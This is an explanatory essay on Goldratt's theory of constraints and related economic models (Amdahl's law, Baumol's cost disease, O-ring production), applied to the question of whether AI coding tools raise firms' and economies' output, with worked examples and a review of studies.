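# Goldratt's theory of constraints and the limits that bottlenecks place on productivity gains from AI

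## Goldratt's theory of how one bottleneck limits a whole factory

The theory of constraints is a theory of management that Eliyahu Goldratt, an Israeli physicist, set out in a 1984 novel called *The Goal*. Its central claim is that at any given time very few things, often just one, hold down what a whole organisation produces. Goldratt called such a thing a constraint, or bottleneck. Speeding up the constraint raises the output of the whole, and speeding up anything else does not. The theory comes from factories, but people now use the same reasoning to argue that AI could make many tasks far quicker without making firms or economies much more productive. (Economists have a related idea, the weak link, with different mathematics behind it.)

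*The Goal* also begins with machines that fail to raise productivity. Alex Rogo manages a failing plant and has three months to save it. He believes the plant's new robots have raised productivity, but Jonah, his old physics professor, asks him a few questions and guesses that they haven't. Rogo and his accountant check the sales figures and find that none of the robots brought an "increase in sales", according to SuperSummary's study guide to *The Goal*. The stock of parts has grown, yet the plant keeps running short of the parts it needs.

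The robots had caused the surplus. According to LitCharts' *The Goal*, they ran at only 30 percent efficiency at first because there was not always work for them. The staff knew that head office would be furious about idle robots, so they had the robots make spare parts. Many of those parts sat unused, waiting for other parts that the plant did not have. The robots had not reduced the payroll either.

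Goldratt had seen people do this in real plants. According to *The evolution of a management philosophy* (Watson, Blackstone and Gardiner, 2007), a neighbour who made chicken coops asked him for help with scheduling in the late 1970s, and he wrote a program that tripled the plant's output. He turned the program into a commercial product, and by 1982 he chaired a company that *Inc.* magazine ranked as the sixth fastest-growing in the United States. In *My Saga to Improve Production* (1996), Goldratt recalled being "extremely frustrated" because he had dozens of clients and had expected thousands. His schedules left some workstations idle at times, but most plants judged workers by how busy they were, so workers sometimes ignored the schedule and made parts for stock. Goldratt wrote the novel, with Jeff Cox, largely to persuade them to stop.

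### Three measures and one rule

Jonah gives Rogo three numbers to watch, all measured in money. Throughput is the rate at which the system makes money through sales. Inventory is the money tied up in things the plant has bought and means to sell. Operating expense is the money it spends turning inventory into throughput, including wages. By these measures the robots were a loss, because throughput stayed flat while inventory and operating expense rose. Elsewhere in the study of production, "throughput" usually means finished output per unit of time. The two meanings differ when goods go unsold, because Goldratt counts goods as throughput only when a customer pays for them.

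For a line of stages in which every unit must pass through each stage, the rule is short. Throughput equals the smallest of the stage capacities:

throughput = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

*The Goal*, a set of teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, describes a production line with three departments. A can handle 100 units a week, B 75 and C 110, so the line finishes 75. Each finished unit earns $100 of profit. For $100,000 the firm can add 25 units a week of capacity at B, which also saves $20,000 a year in direct labour. B's manager looks at the department's own books, counts only the labour savings, and concludes that the investment takes five years to pay for itself. For the whole firm, the 25 extra units a week earn $130,000 a year, and the investment pays for itself in eight to nine months.

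The same rule gives the result of putting the capacity somewhere else:

| Change | A, B, C (units a week) | Output | Extra profit a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 75, 110 | 75 | – |
| 25 more at A | 125, 75, 110 | 75 | $0 |
| 25 more at C | 100, 75, 135 | 75 | $0 |
| 25 more at B | 100, 100, 110 | 100 | $130,000 |
| 50 more at B | 100, 125, 110 | 100 | $130,000 |
| 10 more at A, 35 more at B | 110, 110, 110 | 110 | $182,000 |

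Extra capacity at A can do harm, as it did with Rogo's robots. If A's manager keeps it running at full capacity, A sends B 25 more units every week than B can process, even before any expansion, and after a year 1,300 half-finished units are waiting in front of B.

Improving B raises output only until B reaches 100 units. A then becomes a constraint too, so the gain stops at one third however much the firm spends on B. To raise output further, the firm has to improve both departments at the same time. *Constraint Migration* (Phetmanee, 2026), a formal treatment written with AI tools for cybersecurity in mind, proves that in general throughput rises if and only if every stage tied for slowest gets faster.

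### Herbie and the trouble with a balanced line

In the last row of the table, all three departments have the same capacity and nobody is idle. Jonah tells Rogo that the closer a plant comes to this state, the closer it is to bankruptcy.

Rogo works out why while leading his son's scout troop on a hike. The boys walk in single file, but the line keeps spreading out. The quick boy at the front disappears from view, while Herbie, the slowest, is in the middle and holds up everyone behind him. In *Then Why Did We Buy the NCX-10?*, Stevenson (2012) says the group can move only as fast as Herbie. Rogo also learns how chance affects the line. Every boy's pace varies a little, and no boy can overtake the one in front. When a boy stumbles, he delays everyone behind him, but little of the time he gains by speeding up is passed on, because he can only close the gap ahead of him before he has to slow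 down again.

When the output of each stage varies, a production line can average less than any of its stages would alone. Suppose two consecutive stages each have an even, independent chance of processing 50 or 100 units a week, so each averages 75. With no stock between them, the pair finishes 100 units only when both stages can process 100, which happens one week in four. In the other three weeks it finishes 50, so it averages 62.5. With five such stages in a row, the average falls to about 51.6.

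Stock between the stages reduces the effect of a delay, because a stage can keep working from that stock while the one before it recovers. But holding enough stock is expensive. Trietsch (2004), in *From the Flawed “Theory of Constraints” to Hierarchically Balancing Criticalities (HBC)*, gives figures from a standard queueing model in which jobs arrive at random, at the same average rate as a machine can process them. Keeping the machine busy 95% of the time requires room for 19 jobs, while 99% requires room for 99 and 99.9% requires room for 999.

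Goldratt's answer was to balance the flow of work rather than capacity. Non-constraints keep some slack so they can catch up after a bad week. The constraint sets the pace, as if Herbie were beating a drum, and a rope from Herbie to the front of the line stops the leaders from running ahead. In Rogo's plant, parts took about two weeks to get from the entrance to the bottleneck, so the equivalent of the rope was a rule that material should be released two weeks before the bottleneck would need it, and no sooner.

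### The five focusing steps

Goldratt turned all this into a routine of five steps. The MIT slides match each one to something that Rogo's team does.

1. Identify the constraint. The team finds two: a machine called the NCX-10 and the heat-treatment oven.
2. Exploit it, meaning get the most out of it as it stands. The bottleneck machines no longer stop for lunch. Putting quality control in front of a bottleneck does similar work, since the machine then wastes no time on parts that are already faulty.
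3. Subordinate everything else to that decision. Red and green tags tell workers which parts to handle first.
4. Elevate the constraint, meaning buy or find more capacity. The team brings back an old Zmegma machine and sends some heat treatment to an outside firm.
5. If the constraint has moved, go back to the first step, and do not let inertia become the next constraint. The tags, so useful at first, eventually cause problems of their own.

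Following the steps in order can save money. Changing the lunch break costs almost nothing, but a firm that jumps to the fourth step may buy capacity it already had.

The conventional accounts in the novel make several of these improvements look like mistakes. When the team halves the batches of parts that do not go through a bottleneck, those parts spend far less time in the plant, and the plant's response time drops from between six and eight weeks to three or four. With smaller batches, workers have to set up the machines more often. The accounts charge that labour to each part, so the cost per part appears to rise. But the firm was already paying the workers who do the extra set-ups, and they had previously been idle.

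Lead time, the time one piece of work takes from start to finish, fell there without anyone working faster. Most lead time is spent waiting. Goldratt (2006) wrote in *Standing on the shoulders of Giants* that processing takes up only about 10% of lead time in almost any industrial operation, except process lines and plants that use Toyota's system.

Watson and colleagues distinguish physical constraints, such as a machine, from policy constraints, which are formal or informal rules that limit what a system can produce, and market constraints, where customers want less than the system can make. The habit of judging workers by how busy they look is a policy constraint. The MIT example would have a market constraint if customers would buy only 90 units a week. The expansion at B would then add 15 sales a week rather than 25, worth $78,000 a year instead of $130,000. Rogo's team eventually has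 more capacity than demand, and the fifth step leads it to marketing. Goldratt thought managers often handled this stage badly. Some dismissed the people who provided the spare capacity, which he called "a grave mistake". He wanted managers to sell more instead.

### Objections and evidence

Trietsch, who taught the subject and used parts of the method as a consultant, makes the most damaging technical criticism. Goldratt wanted one designated constraint that was always busy, with enough slack everywhere else to protect it. But when capacities vary by chance, the slowest stage may change from week to week. To keep the constraint in one place, a firm must buy spare capacity at every other stage, which can cost more than it earns. Goldratt's fourth step also works against his own advice, because a firm that keeps expanding its slowest stage moves towards the balanced line he warned against.

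Trietsch proposes instead that the fraction of time each resource is the bottleneck should be about equal to its share of the system's total value. Suppose a group of machines makes up $1 million of a system worth $2.5 million, or 40%. Expanding the group by 1% costs $10,000. If the group is always the bottleneck, the whole system grows by 1% and gains $25,000 in value. If it is the bottleneck only 40% of the time, the expected gain is $10,000, which equals the cost of the expansion, so there is no reason to expand further.

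This seriously weakens Goldratt's slogan that an hour saved at a non-bottleneck is "just a mirage". In the two-stage example above, each stage sometimes limits the other. Making the first stage reliably produce 100 units a week raises average output from 62.5 to 75, with no change to the second. The minimum rule still holds, because the slowest stage sets the output in any one week, but a stage can be worth improving even if it is not usually the constraint. Trietsch concedes that the method "often leads to major successes" in practice, and that when one resource costs far more than the rest, protecting it the way Goldratt advised comes close to the best policy.

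A narrower objection concerns how to choose products when the constraint doesn't have time to make them all. Goldratt's followers rank products by the money each earns per hour of the constraint's time. Linhares (2009), in *Theory of constraints and the combinatorial complexity of the product-mix decision*, showed that this can go wrong when products come in whole units. Suppose the constraint has ten hours free, and one product earns $60 and takes six hours, while another earns $45 and takes five. The first earns more per hour, so a factory following the rule makes one for $60 and has four hours left, too few for either product. Making two of the second would have earned $90. Linhares also proved the general problem NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is both exact and fast on every large case. For a manager this matters less than it may sound. With 1,000 hours to fill in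 the same example, following the rule earns $9,960, and the best possible mix earns $9,990. Sobreiro and Nagano (2012), in *A review and evaluation on constructive heuristics to optimise product mix*, also note that most research on the problem is about shortcuts that find good answers quickly.

Bai (2025), in *Broad and Valuable, But Not Always Applicable, Ideas in ‘The Goal’*, doubts that the five steps suit continuous production, and imagines a juice maker whose slowest stage is pasteurising. Safety rules fix the time and temperature, and unpasteurised juice cannot wait in a buffer. The juice maker still has a bottleneck, but it cannot use the cheap steps to relieve it and would have to buy an expensive new tank.

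Goldratt has also been accused of borrowing his ideas. Trietsch finds earlier academic sources for virtually every important one, above all in the critical path method, a 1950s technique for planning projects around the longest chain of dependent tasks. Goldratt's "Standing on the Shoulders of Giants" partly answers this charge. It credits Henry Ford and Taiichi Ohno, the engineer behind Toyota's production system, with the basic concepts: make flow the main aim, have a mechanism that tells people when not to produce, stop rewarding each workstation for being busy, and keep removing whatever disrupts the flow. Goldratt claims as his own a way of applying these concepts in less stable businesses. The essay does not discuss the academic literature on project planning. The earlier sources weaken Goldratt's claim to have discovered the theory, but they don't affect whether it is right.

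Published results for Goldratt's method are very good, but they give little idea of what the next factory should expect, because firms seldom write up a project that went badly. Mabin and Balderstone (2003), in *The performance of the theory of constraints methodology*, pooled more than 80 applications and found significant improvements in both operations and finances. Goldratt quotes an average cut in lead time of 70% from an earlier review by the same pair. That is an average among successes, since the cases came from published reports and the 2003 paper itself describes them as successful applications. Mabin and Balderstone searched extensively and found no reports of failure, but failures did happen. Watson and colleagues describe several plants that struggled with Goldratt's software, and one customer, M&M Mars, that took the company selling it to court.

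Watson and colleagues interpret the academic tests favourably, reporting that plants using the method outperformed those using rival systems. Other reviewers of the journal literature have found the comparisons inconclusive because most of the articles lack realistic examples or in-depth statistical analysis. Manufacturers were slow to adopt the method. In a 2003 survey, fewer than 5% of American plants used it to drive their improvement work, and one of those 42 plants said it had fully implemented it.

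## Whether faster AI work raises an organisation's output

AI tools now write a great deal of software, and several writers have used Goldratt's rule to argue that this does little for the firms that use them. Murphy, in *If you thought the speed of writing code was your problem*, imagines a manager who announces that AI has raised the amount of code by 40%. Developers submit code as pull requests, bundles of changes that a colleague checks before they go into the product. In Murphy's example, nobody has hired more reviewers, so pull requests wait for days and reviewers approve some without reading them. Teller, in *Theory of constraints, AI, and code review*, and Dubach (2026), in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, also think the work piles up at review.

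The argument has four premises:

1. Every stage of the work is necessary.
2. AI speeds up a stage that was not the constraint.
3. The time saved cannot move to the constraint.
4. The constraint itself does not improve.

If all four hold, output does not change. Murphy goes further and claims that speeding up a non-constraint makes everything worse. A bigger pile of unfinished work lengthens lead time. If a team reviews 10 changes a day and 40 are waiting, a new one waits about four days, and if 80 are waiting, it waits eight. But the team still finishes 10 a day unless the pile slows people down or causes more errors to get through. The team can stop the pile growing by capping the number of open changes, much as the rope did in Rogo's plant.

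### Skipping a stage

Some developers can work with little human review. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone, ships around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans and runs automatic checks before merging any change. Osmani thinks this is reasonable for someone in Chen's position but dangerous for a team with many users. Some firms must also keep human review to comply with SOC 2, a security standard that Teller notes requires at least two people to see every line of code that reaches customers.

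Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code and human effort at later stages. Extra code can therefore make up for a shortage of that effort only slightly. If the elasticity were zero, as in Goldratt's minimum rule, extra code would add nothing without extra review.

### How much faster coding has become

The best-known evidence on coding speed comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In early 2025, it studied 16 experienced developers working on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them 20% faster.

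The result of METR's first trial with developers is now out of date. METR (2026) ran a larger experiment from August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though the margins of error for both groups included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, which were probably the tasks where it helped most. Some developers also worked on something else while AI agents ran, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken.

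AI has improved since then. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script using one of two AI models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it measures progress between models rather than the full benefit of AI.

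Faster work may add less value than the speedup suggests. In a METR (2026) survey, AI users reported working about three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

Whether coding was the constraint in the first place is harder to establish. Dubach cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code takes 25% to 35% of the time spent on software development. This doesn't rule out coding as the constraint, because a stage that takes a quarter of the hours will still hold up the rest if fewer than a quarter of the staff can do it. Murphy lists likelier constraints, including not knowing what users want, being afraid to release changes, and waiting for meetings. These will differ from one firm to the next.

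### Moving the time saved

Suppose half of a firm's staff do task A, the other half do task B, and every product needs both. AI then takes over A completely. If A's staff cannot do B, output stays the same, because B has no more people than before. If they can, B has twice as many people and output doubles. (In the first case the firm could still dismiss A's staff and make the same products with half the workforce. That would raise its productivity but not its output.)

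The second case has a general formula. Let s be the share of working time that a task takes, and let AI make the task k times as fast. Work that used to take one hour now takes 1 − s hours for everything else plus s/k hours for the task. If people can move freely to wherever they are needed, the same staff produce more by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who used this reasoning in 1967 to show the limits of running a program on many processors at once. In the example, s is one half and k is unlimited, so output doubles.

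If coding is 25% to 35% of the work and AI doubles its speed, Amdahl's law gives 14% to 21% more output. Instant coding would give 33% to 54% more. Under Goldratt's rule, output does not rise in either case if review is the constraint and the coders cannot help with it. For example, in a team of 20 where five people code and 15 do everything else, doubling coding speed raises output by 14% only if about two of the five coders move to other work.

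Commentators often conflate the theory of constraints with Amdahl's law. Teller calls the theory "the managementy version of Amdahl's law". Dubach writes that doubling the speed of a machine that feeds a backed-up queue accomplishes nothing, but then calculates that doubling the speed of coding would improve the whole process by 15% to 25%. These results can't both apply to the same team, because the first requires that nobody can move to other work and the second requires that everybody can.

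Many software developers can switch from writing code to reviewing it, because they already do both. Teller recommends that everyone on the team write less and review more. This works less well where only a few people know enough to approve a change, for example to a system that handles payments.

### Evidence from software teams

Most studies find that AI has increased finished software much less than it has increased code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. AI agents, which can carry out long coding tasks semi-independently, raised lines of code by 30%. The number of tasks that firms finished and deployed did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Total employment did not fall detectably either, so firms had not used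 the saved time to cut staff.

This looks like the zero gain Goldratt predicts when a step other than the bottleneck speeds up, but Amdahl's law also fits. If the extra 30% of code means that coding became 1.3 times as fast, and coding is 25% to 35% of the work, output should rise by only 6% to 9%, which is too small a rise to distinguish from none in this study.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang did find a rise. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

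| Measure | Level after adopting AI (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

If the four premises had held for all these developers, releases would not have risen. Some of the 30% increase may reflect who adopts AI and when, since developers starting an ambitious project have more reason to try a new tool. The researchers matched people on their recent activity and ran the same test on tools without AI to reduce this problem, but they did not assign the tools at random.

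In four large app marketplaces, the same researchers found a broad increase in new apps but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. Goldratt counted only sales as throughput, and by a similar standard much of the extra software would count as unsold stock.

Osmani makes a more extreme comparison, writing that AI yields about four times the code for a tenth more delivered value. The figures come from GitClear, which sells code-analysis tools. In *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, Harding (2026) found that regular AI users produced about four times as much as non-users. But many of the regular users were probably senior engineers or worked at start-ups, and they were already productive. Their output was about 25% higher than a year earlier. LeadDev, a trade publication, reports that the increase was 12% on a GitClear measure meant to count durable code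 changes. Osmani therefore sets a difference between users and non-users against a change in the same users over time, and neither figure measures value. Even as tentative evidence, GitClear's data give mixed support to the idea that review is the constraint, because regular users' code took only 3.1 times as much review time as non-users' code.

Surveys by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, linked AI use to lower throughput in 2024 but higher throughput in 2025. In 2024, a rise of 25 percentage points in AI use was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability (how rarely releases cause failures), as Dubach reports. The 2025 survey covered nearly 5,000 professionals, according to *The bottleneck AI coding assistants moved rather than removed*. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reported that AI improved throughput but often reduced stability. Harvey told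 TechTarget that this was no surprise, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second. The surveys rely on what people report about their own teams, and well-run teams may adopt AI sooner.

### Errors that come back as rework

Faster coding can also make the constraint worse, because somebody has to repair the mistakes that reviewers miss. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat this as a queueing problem. Suppose tasks reach a single reviewer at random times, λ of them an hour on average. Each takes an average of m hours of the reviewer's time, including any later repairs, and q is the average of the square of that time, known as its second moment. The average wait before the reviewer starts on a task is then

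wait = λq / (2(1 − λm))

Squaring task times gives long tasks much more weight than short ones. A few very long tasks can therefore lengthen the queue even when the average task gets shorter, because each one delays every task behind it.

Suppose a task done by hand takes one hour on average, with a second moment of 1.25. With AI, a reviewer spends 0.3 hours checking each draft but misses an error in 5% of drafts, and each missed error takes ten hours to repair. The average time falls to 0.8 hours, but the second moment rises to 5.39.

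| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait by hand (hours) | Average wait with AI (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.95 | 11.9 | 10.7 |
| 1.1 | grows without limit | 24.7 |

At 0.5 tasks an hour the reviewer has plenty of spare time, so saving some of the reviewer's time does little to shorten the wait, and the occasional ten-hour repair has a larger effect. AI starts to shorten the wait only at about 0.94 tasks an hour.

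When tasks arrive at a rate of 0.5 an hour, the reviewer finishes them all with or without AI, so AI changes lead time but not throughput. It does raise the maximum the reviewer can handle, from 1 task an hour to 1.25. But if more than 7% of drafts needed the ten-hour repair, each task would on average take more of the reviewer's time with AI than without it, and the maximum would fall below 1 task an hour.

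Bartolucci and Vivo also show why busy reviewers might sensibly check less. Every minute spent checking one draft delays the others in the queue, so the longer the queue, the riskier a draft has to be before it is worth checking. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the minimum chance of error that justifies a check rises from about 11% to 33%. They have not fitted the model to a real team, and it assumes that AI does not improve and that all tasks are alike.

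### Fewer checks and automatic checks

The amount of checking also depends on the order of the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI is good at the middle three steps, it can do them in one go, and the data scientist checks only the report. If it is good at the first, third and fifth steps, the data scientist must check its work three times.

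Suppose, as an invented example, that a task has three steps, each taking an hour by hand, and that each check of AI's work takes half an hour. AI gets each step right 90% of the time and starts again whenever a check fails. Checking each step separately then takes 1.7 hours on average, while checking all three at once, as a chain, takes 0.7. If AI gets each step right only half the time, all three succeed together only one time in eight. Checking the chain then takes four hours on average, longer than the three hours the work would take by hand. Long chains can therefore remain not worthwhile for some time as AI improves, and then become worthwhile quite suddenly.

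Demirer, Horton and colleagues find signs of this in records of how people use AI. The steps people give to AI are next to each other more often than they would be by chance. People give AI fewer of the steps that suit it when those steps are scattered through a process. The records do not show whether people's firms produce more.

Firms can also use AI to check work. Osmani has AI agents sort incoming pull requests by risk, then spends most of the available time on the risky ones. Anthropic, which sells an AI reviewer, says the tool raised the share of its own pull requests that get a substantive review from 16% to 54%. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the GitHub study's researchers expect better AI to relieve the later stages too. This is the most serious weakness in the bottleneck argument as a forecast, because the argument assumes that the constraint will not improve,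 and that assumption was always about particular tools at a particular time.

Osmani warns that an AI system that writes code and another that reviews it may have the same blind spots, and that a code reviewer rarely notices a requirement nobody wrote down. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's law to the decisions that AI cannot guess. Automatic tests can show whether a program does what people asked for, but people still have to work out what to ask for. If one decision in ten needs a person, doubling the size of a project doubles the number of human decisions, however good AI is at the other nine. Liang concedes that this could stop being true if AI learned during a project what people wanted.

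### Changing the rules as well as the tools

*Necessary But Not Sufficient* (2000), a novel about business software by Goldratt, Eli Schragenheim and Carol Ptak, argues that a technology helps only if it reduces a limitation and the firm also changes the rules it adopted to live with that limitation. A factory that calculates its material needs by hand might do so once a month because the calculations take so long. If it buys a computer that can do them overnight but still plans once a month, it gains very little.

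Having a person read every change caused little delay when code was slow to write. As Osmani points out, a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, so reviewers kept up without anyone planning for it. Osmani would now match the review to the harm a mistake could do. A small configuration change would get an automatic check and a glance, while a change to a payments system would get tests, two different AI reviewers and a person who knows the system. If a firm bought the AI reviewers but still made someone read every line, human review would remain its constraint.

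## How Baumol's and O-ring arguments differ from Goldratt's

Writers on AI often support the bottleneck argument with two ideas from economics, Baumol's cost disease and O-ring production. Like Goldratt's theory, both concern complements, or tasks that depend on each other. But the three differ on what happens when one task improves. Under Goldratt's rule, speeding up a non-constraint adds nothing. In Baumol's model, every improvement adds something, though less each time. In O-ring production, improving any task helps, and helps more when the other tasks are done well.

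The O-ring theory is easy to confuse with Goldratt's minimum rule. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) explains the O-ring theory with a car whose weaker parts limit its speed, even though other parts could handle 300 miles an hour. That example illustrates Goldratt's rule instead, because in the O-ring theory improving the stronger parts would also help.

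### Baumol's cost disease

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), Baumol divided economic activities into two kinds. In manufacturing, labour is only a means to an end. Someone buying an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours went into it, so its maker can keep reducing them. In teaching or live music, the labour is more or less the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of the players' combined time, and the audience would not want it done in less.

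Wages in the two kinds of activity rise together in the long run, because workers can leave one for the other. A music school must therefore pay more each year for the same hour of teaching, while a factory covers its higher wages by making more per hour. The cost of the slow activity rises without limit relative to the cost of the fast one.

Suppose people always want equal amounts of two goods. At first, one worker can make one unit of either good in a week. Productivity in the fast good then doubles every decade, productivity in the slow good never changes, and workers move freely between the two. The table shows output in pairs, one unit of each good.

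| Decades passed | Fast good per worker | Pairs per worker | Growth over the decade | Share of workers making the slow good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | – | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.89 | 11% | 89% |

If the workers could not move, output would stay at 0.50, as in Goldratt's factory. Because they can, each doubling frees some of them to make the slow good. But each doubling frees fewer people than the last, and output can never exceed one pair per worker. (These are the gains that Amdahl's law gives, repeated decade after decade.)

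After three decades the slow good costs eight times as much as the fast one. This makes nobody poorer, because the slow good still takes the same amount of work to make, and a worker can now afford 0.89 pairs (one of each good) a week instead of 0.50.

The slowdown depends on people insisting on equal amounts of both goods. If they always spent half their money on each good, half the workers would stay in each activity. Output of the fast good would double every decade indefinitely, while output of the slow good stayed the same. Baumol saw both patterns, as families kept paying rising college fees but hardly anyone still built stately houses.

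Baumol also thought that the nature of an activity determined whether its productivity could grow quickly, and he put retailing in the slow group. That looks doubtful now. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows that American retailers' productivity, allowing for both labour and capital, grew by 1.7% a year from 1987 to 2017, the same rate as the motor industry's.

### O-ring production

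The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather made one kind of component, rubber seals called O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production in which a mistake in any task can spoil the whole product. A worker's quality at a task, q, is the percentage of the product's full value that remains, on average, after the worker has done it. A quality of 95% might describe someone who ruins one product in 20, or someone who always takes 5% off the value. To find the expected value of the product, as a share of its full value, Kremer multiplies the qualities:

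value = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

With ten tasks at 95%, the product is worth 60% of its full value. Perfecting any one task raises this to 63%. If the other nine tasks are only at 80%, the same improvement adds much less, raising the value from 12.8% to 13.4%.

Good workers are therefore worth most to firms that already have good workers. Suppose a product has two tasks, and two of the four available workers have a quality of 90% and two have 50%. Pairing workers of equal quality gives products worth 81% and 25%, or 106% in total. Mixed pairs give 45% each, or 90% in total. Kremer's model predicts that people of similar skill will work together, as Charlie Parker and Dizzy Gillespie did.

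Rogo's team relieved a bottleneck by bringing back an old machine, but adding capacity does not solve an O-ring problem, because Kremer assumes that two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. The gain from improving a single task is also limited, because quality cannot exceed 100%. If a task is already done at 95% quality, even a perfect AI would raise the product's value by only 5.3%.

### When a machine takes over part of a job

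*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) extends Kremer's basic formula to include how workers divide their time. In the model, workers have a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, they spend the time saved on their other tasks and do them better.

For example, suppose a worker spends three hours on each of three tasks, and the quality of a task is proportional to the time spent on it. Each quality starts at 1, and the product is worth $100. A machine then takes over one task and does it as well as the worker did. The worker now has 4.5 hours for each of the other two, so their qualities rise to 1.5 and the product is worth 1 × 1.5 × 1.5 × $100, or $225. If the machine takes over two tasks, the worker spends all nine hours on the third and the product is worth $300. If it takes over all three, the worker has nothing left to do and the value falls back to $100.

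This is why wages can rise when AI automates part of a job, although the worker and the firm may split the gain in different ways. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor, who had already used Kremer's model in 2015 to argue that automating some steps makes the remaining human ones more valuable.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that automation may be profitable only when several tasks are automated together. Suppose the machine in the same example does each task at a quality of 2 but costs $400 per task.

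| Tasks automated | Value of the product | Cost of the machine | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 1 | $450 | $400 | $50 |
| 2 | $1,200 | $800 | $400 |
| 3 | $800 | $1,200 | −$400 |

A firm that considered one task at a time would automate nothing, even though automating two together would pay well. If the machine's quality rose gradually from 1, a firm that considered tasks together would automate nothing until quality passed about 1.73, and would then automate two at once. Demirer and colleagues also predict sudden jumps in automation, but their reason is that neighbouring steps can share one check.

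Many estimates of how much AI threatens a job add up scores for each of its tasks. Gans and Goldfarb argue that this overstates job losses when tasks are complements. In their example, a machine that does two-thirds of a job makes the worker's remaining task more valuable. But Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, points out that adopting AI is costly, so firms have more reason to do it where they can automate a whole job. Jobs with few tasks are therefore most at risk.

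### The case of radiologists

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. A year later, an AI model called CheXNet could detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Yet there are more radiologists today, and they earn more, as Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The Mayo Clinic has 55% more radiologists than it did when Hinton made his forecast, according to a *New York Times* story cited in *AI and the radiologist apocalypse that wasn't*, from Faster, Please!

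Jones explains this by saying that a radiologist's tasks are complements. Radiologists do more than read scans, so automating the reading can raise the value of their other work. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because AI can take over all of their tasks.

The number of radiologists is weak evidence by itself. As *radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* argues, the supply of radiologists is artificially limited, so a fall in demand might reduce their pay without reducing their number. Since their pay has risen, demand has probably risen too. That fits Gans and Goldfarb's account, but it would also happen if doctors ordered many more scans or rules required a radiologist to approve each result. Such a rule would be a policy constraint in Goldratt's sense.

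The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raised a more serious difficulty in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. Narayanan knew of no task that anyone had identified at which radiologists still beat AI, and suggested that economists may be missing something when they treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Few people could split their own job into well-defined tasks and believe that automating each one would automate the whole job. If Narayanan is right, the example of radiologists shows that a job can survive the automation of its listed tasks, but not that the O-ring model explains why.

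### How much infinite output would add

Economists can compare these cases with one number, the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how easily one task's output can stand in for another's. At zero it cannot do so at all, and below one every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use it to ask how much an economy would gain if AI made some of its tasks infinitely productive. If nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

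(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the cost share of the automated tasks, the fraction of total spending that goes to them before automation.

The derivation is simplest when σ is 0.5. Total output is then one divided by a sum in which each task's term is its importance divided by its output. A scarce task has a large term, which holds total output down. In competitive markets, a task's share of the sum equals its cost share. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so it makes up about 2% of the sum. If software output became infinite, its term would fall to zero, leaving 98% of the sum. Total output would be multiplied by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%.

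For other values of σ below one, the equation raises total output and each task's output to the power (1 − σ)/σ. Automation still removes a fraction s of the sum, and solving for total output gives the exponent σ/(1 − σ).

Jones and Tonetti also consider automating all cognitive work, which they take to be half of all labour. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, so cognitive work's share of GDP, s, is one third.

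| σ | Gain from infinite software | Gain from automating half of all labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti give the gain at 0.3 as 18%, but their formula gives 19%. Conversable Economist reports the 19% as the result of replacing half of all economic inputs, but in that case s would be one half and the gain would be 35%.

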